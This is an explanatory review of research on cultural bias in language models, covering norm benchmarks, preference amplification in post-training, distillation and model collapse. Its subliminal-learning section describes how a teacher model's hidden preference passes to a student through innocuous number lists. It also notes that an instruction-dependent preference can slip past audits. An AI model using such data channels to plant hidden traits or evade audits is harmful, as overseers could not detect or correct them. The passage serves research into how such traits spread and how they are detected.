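| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 (0.38–0.49) | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 (0.41–0.55) | 0.33 | 0.40 |

In all four models' ratings, the differences between societies were less than half as large as in the survey. Within a single society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so a general tendency toward moderate ratings doesn't explain the smaller differences. The models' ratings closely tracked which scenarios are acceptable within a society, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but largely failed to capture how one society differs from another.

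The low correlations are arguably a bigger problem than the compression. A careful forecaster who knew little about each society would also keep every estimate close to the world average. Estimates that minimize squared error have a spread ratio equal to their correlation. The models' spread ratios are higher than their correlations, so their estimates vary between societies more than the correlations justify. Exaggerating the estimates would make the societies look less alike but would not make the estimates more accurate.

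Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Models did best on behaviours that people consider vulgar, perhaps because people write about those differences more explicitly.

Errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. This weakens the evidence that models serve rich societies better. All four models also captured more of what distinguishes Asian societies from the world average than of what distinguishes Western ones.

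Asking in the local language helped modestly. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread. Some of the extra variation probably reflected the language rather than the society. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers in English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States just behind. These default ratings reflect the models' own picture of America, which is partly wrong. Actual answers from between 3 and 23 other societies matched the default ratings better than Americans' answers did.

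The survey is an imperfect standard because about 70% of its respondents were students and its samples do not represent whole populations. But students' answers alone were almost identical to the full results, and asking GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings barely improved its correlation.

### Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.4

The study includes two generations of models from the same company, released about seven months apart. GPT-5.4 had a lower spread ratio than GPT-5 (0.43 against 0.49) and a slightly lower correlation (0.24 against 0.27). The intervals for the spread ratios overlap, and the order of the correlations reverses after correction for noise. The results therefore give no evidence that the newer model reflects cultural differences more accurately or that bias grows with each generation.

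Both models ran on their default settings, so GPT-5 reasoned before every answer, while GPT-5.4 never did. Any benefit of the newer training could have offset the loss of reasoning. The language of the prompt also matters. In the test with local languages, GPT-5.4 had the higher spread ratio, at 0.72 against 0.58.

Two models can't establish a trend, but they can count against the idea that every new release greatly improves this kind of knowledge, at least for people who use the default settings. A later generation could still differ. Eriksson and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to check drafts of their paper, but these were not among the four they tested.

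### Giving advice that fits local norms

A model may have learned a norm and still fail to apply it when giving advice, as the tests on local taboos showed. *CultureForest* (2026) tests whether larger models are better at applying what they have learned. It has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each based on three local norms from the Cultural Atlas, a reference site. The easy version is multiple choice. In the medium version, the model must judge each option separately and get all of them right. In the hard version, it writes its own answer, and a small model trained for the purpose scores how well the answer respects the three norms, on a scale from -100 to 100.

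Larger models scored higher in all three versions. The researchers conclude that size did not reduce the gap between the best- and worst-scoring regions, and that the gap widened in the medium version. Reasoning before answering brought only small gains. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with reasoning in all three versions, falling from 48.0 to 45.5 in the hard version.

Their full results partly contradict the conclusion about size. In the hard version, the gap between the best and worst regions was 72 to 89 points for the 14 leading models and 91 to 101 points for the five small ones. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average and the smallest gap. So the leading models seem to perform somewhat more evenly across regions when they write their own answers, though a gap of 72 points is still very large.

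A small gap can be misleading. On the medium version, Phi-3.5-mini's gap was only 3.6 points because it answered just 0.5% of the questions correctly on average. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 46 points, but it answered 53% correctly and was more accurate for every region. The gap also compares only the best and worst regions, which need not be a Western country and a non-Western one.

Larger models were better at using their knowledge. The smallest Qwen3.5 models did about equally well whether or not they knew the relevant norms. Knowing the norms clearly improved the answers of models with 4 billion parameters or more. Adding the norms to the prompt also helped, but the benefit stopped growing in the larger models, so more size alone may not fix the remaining failures.

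### Predicting opinions

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the spread of answers to World Values Survey questions. The prompts described groups by country, age, sex, education and other characteristics. Canada was the only rich Western country among the 17 places in the survey data.

The team began with 85 models from the collection of Held and colleagues, all trained on the same English web text. Predictions improved steadily as the amount of computing increased, even for Myanmar, one of the places that English web text covers least.

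The researchers then tested 35 existing models of up to 70 billion parameters, with different data and training. They checked whether models that do well on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming also predict opinions well. General ability explained 60% of the differences between models in predicting opinions for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. It tended to explain more for places whose large cities appeared more often in a sample of web text (a rank correlation of 0.8).

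These results are consistent if real models improve partly because of things that don't help with Pakistan, such as more training in programming. A developer who makes a model generally better can expect it to understand Canadians better, but can't assume the same for Pakistanis.

Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times as much computing could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. That looks optimistic, because they extend a straight line well beyond the models they trained, and the line must flatten at some point since the error can't fall below zero. They also tested only base models, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

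### Better Danish, more Danish values?

If models learned a culture's values along with its language, a model that wrote better Danish would also reflect Danish opinion better. *Multilingual != Multicultural* tests this by asking models, in four languages, to imagine a survey of ten people on subjects such as work, religion and the environment. It then compares the share of imagined respondents who favour each statement with real survey results. The prompts never mention a country, so the language is the only clue to which country is meant.

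In Google's Gemma models (2 to 27 billion parameters), better language skills were associated with closer agreement in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. In three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, the link was clearly positive only in English, and it was close to zero in Danish and negative in Dutch. The published version of *Multilingual != Multicultural* adds the OLMo family, which also gave inconsistent results.

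The study also checks whether the models' answers were closer to American opinion than to local opinion. In Dutch, five of the six models leaned American, but the lean weakened as the Gemma models got larger. Three of the six leaned American in Danish, mainly the early or small ones, and none did in Portuguese. This is some evidence that a gap is closing, though only between the United States and other Western countries.

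Noise limits all these comparisons. A model's consistency predicted its agreement with local opinion better than its language skills did, so newer models may seem to agree more only because their answers are steadier. Even the best models' answers had a correlation of only about 0.4 with real opinion. The models are also old, and three OpenAI models are a small sample for judging a trend. The earlier map study, which followed five OpenAI models, also found no trend on the secular-traditional axis.

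Models that interpret images show a similar lack of progress. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) showed models pictures of the same person in different religious, national and economic settings and asked what the person valued. They compared the answers with surveys on loyalty, authority and purity. The results for four versions of InternVL3, from 1 to 38 billion parameters, showed no strong trend with size.

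Models of every size made the same error. In the World Values Survey, people with lower incomes care more about authority, but the models attributed such values more to people in richer settings. The smallest InternVL3 model got the order exactly backwards (a correlation of -1.00), and no larger version fixed the error. In the Qwen family, the correlation went from -0.50 in an older model to -0.83 in a newer, larger one. With only three income levels to rank, a small change in the order can produce a difference that large.

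The newer Qwen model improved in another respect. The correlation between its ranking of countries and one moral survey rose to 0.73, from -0.07 for the older model. But its agreement on religious groups fell from 0.41 to 0.19. A newer model can therefore correct one bias while another stays the same or gets worse.

### Why has mathematics improved faster?

Models have improved much faster at mathematics than at describing other societies. One likely reason is that a program can check mathematical answers, so developers can reward millions of correct solutions during training without asking anyone's opinion. Ziems and colleagues point out that developers explicitly aim for progress on tasks with clear answers but don't prioritize predicting people's opinions in training.

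Someone has to ask Vietnamese people whether singing on a bus is acceptable in Vietnam, because no program can work it out. The survey of everyday norms needed more than 25,000 participants and over ten months to cover 150 scenarios. Training a model on the results might improve it only on similar questions. People in the same society also disagree, so there is often no single answer to reward during training.

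Reasoning is also less useful for norms. A model can't derive which flowers French people associate with death the way it can derive a theorem from axioms. It has to have read about the custom or find a source that describes it. This fits the small effect of reasoning in *CultureForest* and the finding of Ziems and colleagues that skill in predicting Canadian opinion correlated more closely with everyday common sense than with programming or multi-step reasoning.

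But automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. The exam questions used by Romanou and colleagues have answer keys, yet models still do much worse on facts found mainly in local sources. Developers could make faster progress on those facts by collecting more local text.

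## Does a model pass its biases to the models it teaches?

A student model trained on a teacher model's output often picks up some of the teacher's preferences, even when the output is unrelated to them. In most experiments the effect is small, unless the two models started out identical or the student is trained to match the teacher's output probabilities. Students can also end up less biased than their teachers.

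### Copying answers and copying probabilities

Developers use distillation mainly to make a cheap model (the student) behave like an expensive one (the teacher). According to *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026), the student can train either on the teacher's answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

When a student trains on sampled answers, the teacher responds to a set of prompts, and training makes the student more likely to write the same responses. Suppose a teacher continues "The bride wore" with "white" 90% of the time and "red" 10%. A sample of ten continuations has about a one in three chance of containing no "red", and the student then has no evidence that red is an option.

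When a student trains on output probabilities, it gets both figures at once. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = average over all positions in the text of Σ p_S × ln(p_S / p_T)

Here p_S is the student's probability for a token, p_T is the teacher's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. In the wedding example, a student that gives each colour 50% has a loss of 0.51. A student that always says "white" has a loss of only 0.11, even though it never says "red". For some experiments, Tang and colleagues swap p_S and p_T, which would make the second student's loss infinite. Both formulas lead to the same result for a student that can match its teacher exactly, but for a smaller student that can't,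 the choice could determine whether it still mentions a minority custom.

In this method, the student can also write the training text, while the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. A preference can then pass from teacher to student even though the teacher wrote none of the text.

A student model can do well on average and still have its teacher's weaknesses. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* cites earlier work on image recognition in which distillation improved average accuracy but could amplify errors on difficult classes. A student language model could similarly improve overall while doing worse in Zulu.

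### How a teacher acquires a preference

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a teacher model's preferences reflect its own training, using opinions whose proportions they controlled. They took survey questions from the Pew Research Center and compared three pairs of American groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and Evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

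The team used half of the questions for training, each in 25 rewordings. For every pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three base models on these sets: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B.

The training used three common methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it generates several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score best more likely. Every model began with SFT, because a base model has to learn to reply with an option number. Some received no further training, and others were then trained with DPO, GRPO or both, in either order.

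Liu and colleagues then counted the questions on which a model gave the most common answer of group 1 (n₁) or of group 2 (n₂):

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

An agreement of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. If p is group 1's share of the training answers, amplification measures how much more lopsided the model is than its data:

amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5
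amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

For example, after supervised fine-tuning on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama gave the Democratic answer on 72% of the questions where it sided with either party. Its amplification was therefore 72 − 60 = 12 percentage points.

The table shows the published scores averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. Training included reworded versions of the "covered" questions but no version of the "uncovered" ones.

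| Training | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions the training data covered, the models exaggerated the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training. On questions the data didn't cover, they also shifted towards the majority in the data, but usually by less than its share.

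Part of the amplification comes from counting only each model's most likely answer. A model that has learned a 60–40 split perfectly will still choose the majority's answer on nearly every question. The same effect can turn a mild Western majority into a uniform default. When the team used the full probabilities instead, amplification was smaller for all five kinds of training but did not disappear. It also persisted when they mixed in five times as many general knowledge questions as opinion questions, and when they started from finished chat models.

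The low score for GRPO is a little surprising, because Liu and colleagues ran it with no penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour. In the idealised calculation for reward training, a weaker penalty means a larger exaggeration. They attribute the low score to the fact that GRPO learns from differences between a model's own answers. Once a model gives nearly the same answer every time, especially after DPO, it has little left to learn from. Real training can therefore produce much less exaggeration than the calculation predicts.

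Models that wrote out reasoning before answering learned the bias in their training data but mostly did not exaggerate it, favoring each side about as often as the data did. For SFT and DPO, however, GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning examples to justify answers it had been given. The models therefore saw arguments for both sides in fixed proportions, and the result may not apply to a model that works out its own view.

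### Resetting a preference

A developer can try to train a bias out of a model before using that model as a teacher. Liu and colleagues tested this with eleven models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from almost none to almost complete.

A second round of SFT brought all eleven starting models back to an even balance. Roughly balanced data, with 40–60% Democratic answers, was enough even for the most partisan models. DPO with balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to reach an even balance. When DPO or GRPO alone followed SFT, there were at most two models that no data mixture could balance. Combining DPO and GRPO raised this number in most cases. With DPO first, it was four for Llama, five for Qwen and eight for OLMo. With GRPO first, it was three, seven and zero, respectively.

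However, the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. This may partly explain why SFT succeeded at erasing old preferences. Raising the learning rate for DPO might produce a different result, but it might also weaken the model's other abilities.

A model can also look balanced, or even biased the other way, while its earlier preference remains easy to recover. The team took models that had learned Republican answers first and Democratic answers later, and undid half of the change from the final stage of training. In models with two stages, this switched 59% of the Democratic answers back to Republican ones, but it switched none of the answers of models that had been Republican throughout. Further training on 40 examples from the other side also had more effect on the converted models. With three training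 stages, it switched 83% of their answers, compared with 25% for the models that had always been Republican.

This matters for successors because developers often make them by training an existing model further. Two models with the same score on a bias test could respond very differently to that training. Standard tests for social bias may not reveal the difference either, since their results did not consistently change with the models' opinions.

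When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the training data usually reversed too. A model trained on mostly Democratic answers then tended to give more Republican ones. Such a model has probably learned in part to favour certain option numbers, so it isn't certain that the models learned opinions in the ordinary sense. Ordinary chat models had a milder form of this problem, giving different answers about half the time when the options appeared in reverse.

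### Passing preferences on through ordinary tasks

Liu and colleagues then used some of these models as teachers. For each pair of groups and each kind of training, they chose two Llama models with opposite leanings, such as one that gave mostly Democratic answers and one that gave mostly Republican answers. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, without discussing opinions with their students. The tests were WinoGrande, in which a model works out which of two things a sentence refers to; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

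Three smaller models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, each trained on one teacher's answers to one test. The team then gave the students the opinion questions and calculated a preference gap:

preference gap = agreement of the student of teacher 1 − agreement of the student of teacher 2

A positive gap means that the students differ in the same direction as their teachers. The average gap was positive for every kind of teacher training, every pair of groups, every test and every student model. The average gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

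| Model | Gap, questions covered in the teacher's training | Gap, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The students took on between 2% and 13% of the difference between their teachers. A gap this size in any one pair of students could be chance, since retraining a larger model with different random choices typically changed its agreement by 1 to 8 points. The consistent direction is more convincing because each average covers 45 pairs.

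Some of the transfer may come from students copying their teachers' preference for an option number. On WinoGrande, where the answers are "1" and "2", some teachers chose "1" for 13% of the questions and others for 95%. A student that copied this habit would seem to have changed its opinions when later given numbered options. But the gap also appeared when the teachers had answered with letters or written out solutions to mathematics problems, so numbering can't easily explain all of it.

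The teachers were also poor. They had trained only on opinion questions, and learning from them cut the Qwen student's mathematics score from 68.9% to 29.6%. A developer would normally choose a teacher that improves the student, and the experiment can't show whether a good teacher would pass on its preferences more or less easily.

All the groups in this study are American, so applying its results to differences between cultures is an inference. The mechanism doesn't obviously depend on nationality. If 80% of the example answers reflect American family norms, SFT would probably produce a model that favours those norms on more than 80% of similar questions. It's less clear how much of that preference a student would acquire. The experiment limited the students to data without opinions, whereas real distillation data often includes stories, advice and essays, with names, foods and judgements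 about family life that a student can copy directly.

Chinese models answer value questions much like American ones, and Haslett and colleagues suggested that some may have trained on American models' output. If that output consisted only of mathematics and multiple-choice answers, it would probably explain little of the resemblance, since the gaps here are small. Copying open-ended conversations could have a larger effect.

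### Preferences hidden in numbers

Before this study, Alex Cloud and colleagues had already found that a trait can pass between models through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
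3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

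They explained it by the fact that teacher and student start as copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. Let θ₀ be the connection strengths of the shared starting model, θ_T those of the teacher after it has acquired the trait, and δ the change that the number lists make to the student. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

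|δ|² − 2 δ·(θ_T − θ₀)

The dot product is positive when the student's change points partly in the same direction as the teacher's. When it is, and δ is small enough, the whole expression is negative and the student has moved closer to the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains why the directions should match for a single training step. The models start out identical, so each connection has the same influence on both models' outputs. A step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's therefore can't, on balance, point away from the change that made the teacher different.

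A toy model has two connection strengths, a and b, which both start at zero. Its number output is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student that starts with both strengths at zero is then trained only to produce the same number. Both strengths affect that number equally, so training raises each of them to 0.5. The student's number output now matches the teacher's, and the student has also acquired half of the teacher's liking for cats.

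Now suppose the student is a different model, whose number output is b − a. Training it to produce a 1 raises b to 0.5 and lowers a to −0.5, so it likes cats less than before. The same numbers could therefore push the trait in either direction in unrelated models.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that, even for identical models, the original proof covers only the student's first update. Later updates start from a different place and need not keep moving the student towards the teacher. A teacher that has changed a lot gives a clearer signal at first, but a student may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

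### Is it an artifact?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on a particular training method called LoRA. It leaves the original connection strengths W₀ frozen and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the addition. A low rank restricts the model to simple changes, which may link the numbers to the animal.

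The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the liking for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights directly, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

The preference for wolves also depended heavily on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student trained under Qwen's default instructions named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested under the same instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. With no instructions, the figure was 12.9%. Another student, trained under instructions that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9% of the time under those instructions and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default ones. An audit that used different instructions from those in training could easily miss such a preference, and users might rarely trigger it.

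Tang and colleagues found that the preference still transferred without LoRA, when they trained every connection strength in Pythia-160M, a small research model. They needed a much higher learning rate than the usual training algorithm uses, which could be why other teams had missed the effect. The result contradicts the claim in Nief and colleagues' title, but not their evidence that the effect is fragile.

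Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) argues that they must. It describes the teacher as a kind of random network that scrambles its preference into the numbers, so that only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference. In October, Tang and colleagues reported transfer between models with different initial weights, training text, sizes and architectures. They had to train new models for the comparison because published models that were supposed to have different initial weights did not.

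They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The first column of figures below gives the share of runs in which a student favoured the animal more than every control did. The second gives the median increase in the animal's probability, in percentage points, for those runs only.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
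|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different start and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The teacher and student therefore don't need a shared start, but having one makes a very large difference in Pythia. The medians understate this difference because they leave out the 81% of runs between unrelated Pythia models in which the student did not beat every control. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. In OLMo, where training did little damage, a teacher that was the same model as the student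 had about four times the effect of an unrelated teacher.

It is also unclear which feature of the numbers carries the preference. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's replies, and most of the effect vanished, which suggested that their order mattered. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used it. In Pythia, 40–92% of the effect survived, so slight differences in how often the teacher used each number were often enough to pass on the preference, but in OLMo only 5–36% survived.

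### Copying a teacher's probabilities

The difference between related and unrelated models mostly disappeared when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. In these experiments, the teacher had a preference for bears. The student continued ordinary web text and other documents, and the researchers removed passages that mentioned bears. Students still acquired some of the preference, whether or not they shared a starting point with the teacher. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations.

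This form of transfer is easier to explain than transfer through number lists. Even if the text never mentions bears, the teacher may give the word "bear" a slightly higher probability at many positions, and the student can copy that. When Tang and colleagues had the student copy only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals, much less of the preference transferred. In a similar test with Pythia-160M as the teacher and the larger Pythia-410M as the student, almost none of it transferred.

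The ordinary explanation may matter more for cultural defaults. A teacher model that associates brides with white dresses will give "white" a high probability wherever a bride's dress comes up, and filtering the text for obvious cultural content would not remove that signal. Companies always have access to their own models' full probabilities but usually not to their competitors', so this kind of inheritance is probably most likely between successive models from the same developer.

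A larger model can acquire a preference from a smaller teacher. Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little of it when any of them was the teacher. Testing a teacher's preference also doesn't reliably show how much of it a student will acquire. Some teachers had about equally strong preferences for bears but passed them on to very different degrees, depending on whether the preference had appeared at the start or the end of the documents they had trained on.

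The traits tested are much simpler than a culture's values. Nearly all the experiments concern favourite animals, with a few on trees and colours, and most of the detailed results come from a model with only 160 million parameters. Millions of pages of text reinforce a cultural default, while nothing comparable reinforces a liking for bears. A student that already picked up its teacher's Western lean in pretraining might change very little.

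Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, come somewhat closer to studying culture. They gave teachers preferences for animals, colours and 30 cities grouped by world region. The teachers produced number lists and, in some experiments, mathematics solutions and computer code. The researchers then measured how much each student's probability of naming every other item in the category had risen.

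Preferences spread to similar items in all 30 main experimental settings. A teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of cases, some other item gained more than the teacher's favourite did. A preference for one city also tended to spread to others in its region. If cultural preferences behave the same way, a teacher with a narrow preference might give its student a general lean towards a region, and a test for the exact preference would miss it. But every student in this study started as a copy of its teacher, which is the condition most favourable to transfer.

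### Students that are less biased than their teachers

Older work shows that a student doesn't always move towards its teacher. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had models answer 52,000 general prompts and trained other models on the answers. They measured social bias with BBQ, a test that describes people in a situation and asks a question the description doesn't answer. A score of zero means no bias, and a positive score means the model tends to answer with a stereotype.

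The table shows how Llama2-7B changed after learning from Mixtral, a larger model with more bias in every category. The last column shows the effect of training Llama2-7B on its own answers.

| Kind of bias | Llama2-7B before | Mixtral (teacher) | After learning from Mixtral | After learning from itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20.27 | 24.89 | 21.41 | 18.70 |
| Gender | 7.02 | 10.05 | 3.49 | 8.07 |
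| Race | 0.35 | 2.88 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Religion | 6.33 | 9.00 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Disability | 5.66 | 10.80 | 2.19 | 5.78 |
| Nationality | 1.88 | 10.65 | 5.78 | 5.06 |

Bias fell in three categories and rose in three, although copying the teacher should have raised it in all six. In nationality, the category closest to Western bias, the student's score rose towards its teacher's. But it rose almost as much when the student trained on its own answers, so most of the increase probably came from the extra training or the prompts. The fall in religious bias may have a similar cause. Only the falls in gender and disability bias seem specific to learning from Mixtral, though the published scores have no margins of error.

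Other traits also changed in unexpected directions. Llama2-7B's answers grew from an average of 197 tokens to 330 after it learned from Mixtral, whose own answers averaged 148. Students' judgements of other models' answers changed more predictably, and Shimabucoro and colleagues found that students generally agreed more with their teachers after training about which of two answers was better. A student that later grades answers to train another model could pass on its teacher's preferences even where its own answers are less biased.

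These models are several generations old, and BBQ measures stereotypes about groups in American society, so the figures are weak evidence about cultural bias in current models. They are still some evidence that distillation doesn't simply copy the teacher's biases.

A student model can also lose corrections that a developer made to its teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) applied eight bias-reduction methods to teacher models and then distilled those teachers into students. Bias here meant relying on misleading shortcuts in the data, and many students did this more than their teachers. Corrections survived best when teacher and student were similar in size, and starting the student from the teacher's connection strengths helped. However, the experiments on hidden preferences suggest that unwanted traits also pass most easily between models with a shared starting point.

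## Does bias grow when each generation learns from the last?

A mild bias can grow large when each model is trained on the previous one's output, depending mainly on how developers sample that output and how much new human text they add. In experiments that repeat this training over generations, rare forms of language disappear first, while gender stereotypes grow in only some set-ups. These experiments did not measure which culture a model defaults to or which values its answers reflect, so the idea that Western bias compounds over generations is still an inference.

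### A minority answer over many rounds

Suppose that in a collection of human text, 10% of breakfasts include rice and the other 90% include bread. A model learns these proportions perfectly and then writes new text at a temperature of 0.8. With two options, this raises the odds to the power of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The odds of rice are 1 to 9 in the human text, so in the model's text they are

(1/9)^1.25 ≈ 0.064

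which is a share of 6.0%. A second model that learns only from this output mentions rice 3.1% of the time, and a third 1.4%.

The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the training data. In the middle case, developers keep all earlier text and add an equal amount of model output each round, but no new human text. In the last case, half of each round's data is new human text with the original 10%, and the other half comes from the latest model.

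| Round | Only the last model's output | All earlier text kept | Half new human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

Keeping the old text slows the loss but doesn't stop it, because human text makes up a shrinking share of the total. With a steady supply of new human text, rice settles at 6.8% of the training data and 3.7% of what the model writes.

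At a temperature of 1, rice would stay at 10% on average in all three cases. Chance could still remove a rarer custom, as it could remove the red wedding dress from a small sample. Later models that learn only from this text couldn't recover it. A temperature of 1 also won't prevent this bias if post-training has already made the majority's answer more likely, as reward training often does.

### Model output on the web

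Taori and Hashimoto analysed this process in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), shortly before ChatGPT's release. Google researchers had already started watermarking their translation system's output because they feared the system would learn from its own translations online.

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women in healthcare, where nothing in the pictures shows whether a woman is a nurse or a doctor. The existing labels include twice as many nurses as doctors. A program that always picks the most likely label will call every new woman a nurse, which skews the next training set further. Picking labels at random in the learned proportions keeps the ratio the same.

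They also proved a limit on how far such a loop can go. Suppose each round adds m examples from people and k from the latest model, and a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. Then, after any number of rounds,

total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

If people and models contribute equally, the bias can grow by at most 2δ. If people contribute only a tenth of the new examples, the limit is 10δ.

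This limit does little to protect small minorities. At a temperature of 0.8, an option's share of the output can differ from its share of the data by up to about five percentage points. If half the training text is new human writing, the limit is therefore ten points, and a 10% minority could vanish and still be within it. In the breakfast example, rice loses 6.3 points.

In their experiments, the loop was stable for simple image classification, although retraining made the classifier both more accurate and more biased. Gender bias grew considerably when a model labelled people's roles in pictures. When language models continued toxic prompts, toxicity and repetition increased over the rounds, but much less with random sampling than with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation.

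### Model collapse and the reply

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models that learn from earlier models' output. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues reported that rare parts of the original data disappear when developers train models indiscriminately on such output. As *Technohybridism* (2026) recounts, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if model output accumulates alongside human data instead of replacing it.

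Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, mention a 2025 paper that found eight definitions. A model can avoid collapse in the sense that its average error stays low and still lose a minority's customs. In the breakfast example, keeping all earlier text would hardly affect an average dominated by bread, yet the share of rice still falls from 6.0% to 1.8% in ten rounds. *SynthSentry* (2026), which reviews the theory, notes that collapse removes the rare end of the data rather than weakening everything equally, and recommends measuring rare items directly instead of relying on averages.

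Human text may also become harder to find. *ForTIFAI* (2025) cites projections that models could produce most newly available training data by 2030. It proposes that a model in training ignore tokens it already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to come from another model. In its experiments, models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. This result doesn't show whether the extra tolerance protects text about small cultures.

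### Ten generations in three languages

Some researchers compare model collapse to iterated learning, in which people pass a language or skill along a chain of learners. Guo and colleagues cite a 2007 proof that a chain of ideal learners ends up reflecting the assumptions they all started with, whatever examples the first one saw. In 2024 Ren and colleagues extended this proof to language models, showing that each round amplifies a model's initial bias if the model learns from examples roughly as an ideal statistician would.

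This kind of drift doesn't always favour the majority in the data. Suppose half the stories in a collection are set in Kenya, but a model's own bias would set only 5% there. If each new model's output reflects nine-tenths its training data and one-tenth that bias, Kenya's share is 45.5% after one round and 20.7% after ten, and it approaches 5% in the long run. A balanced starting collection would therefore not protect later models unless they also received new human text.

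Guo and colleagues tested the comparison on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, the model generated 50,000 continuations of short prompts at a temperature of 0.8, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. Because every generation started from the same base model, changes could pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

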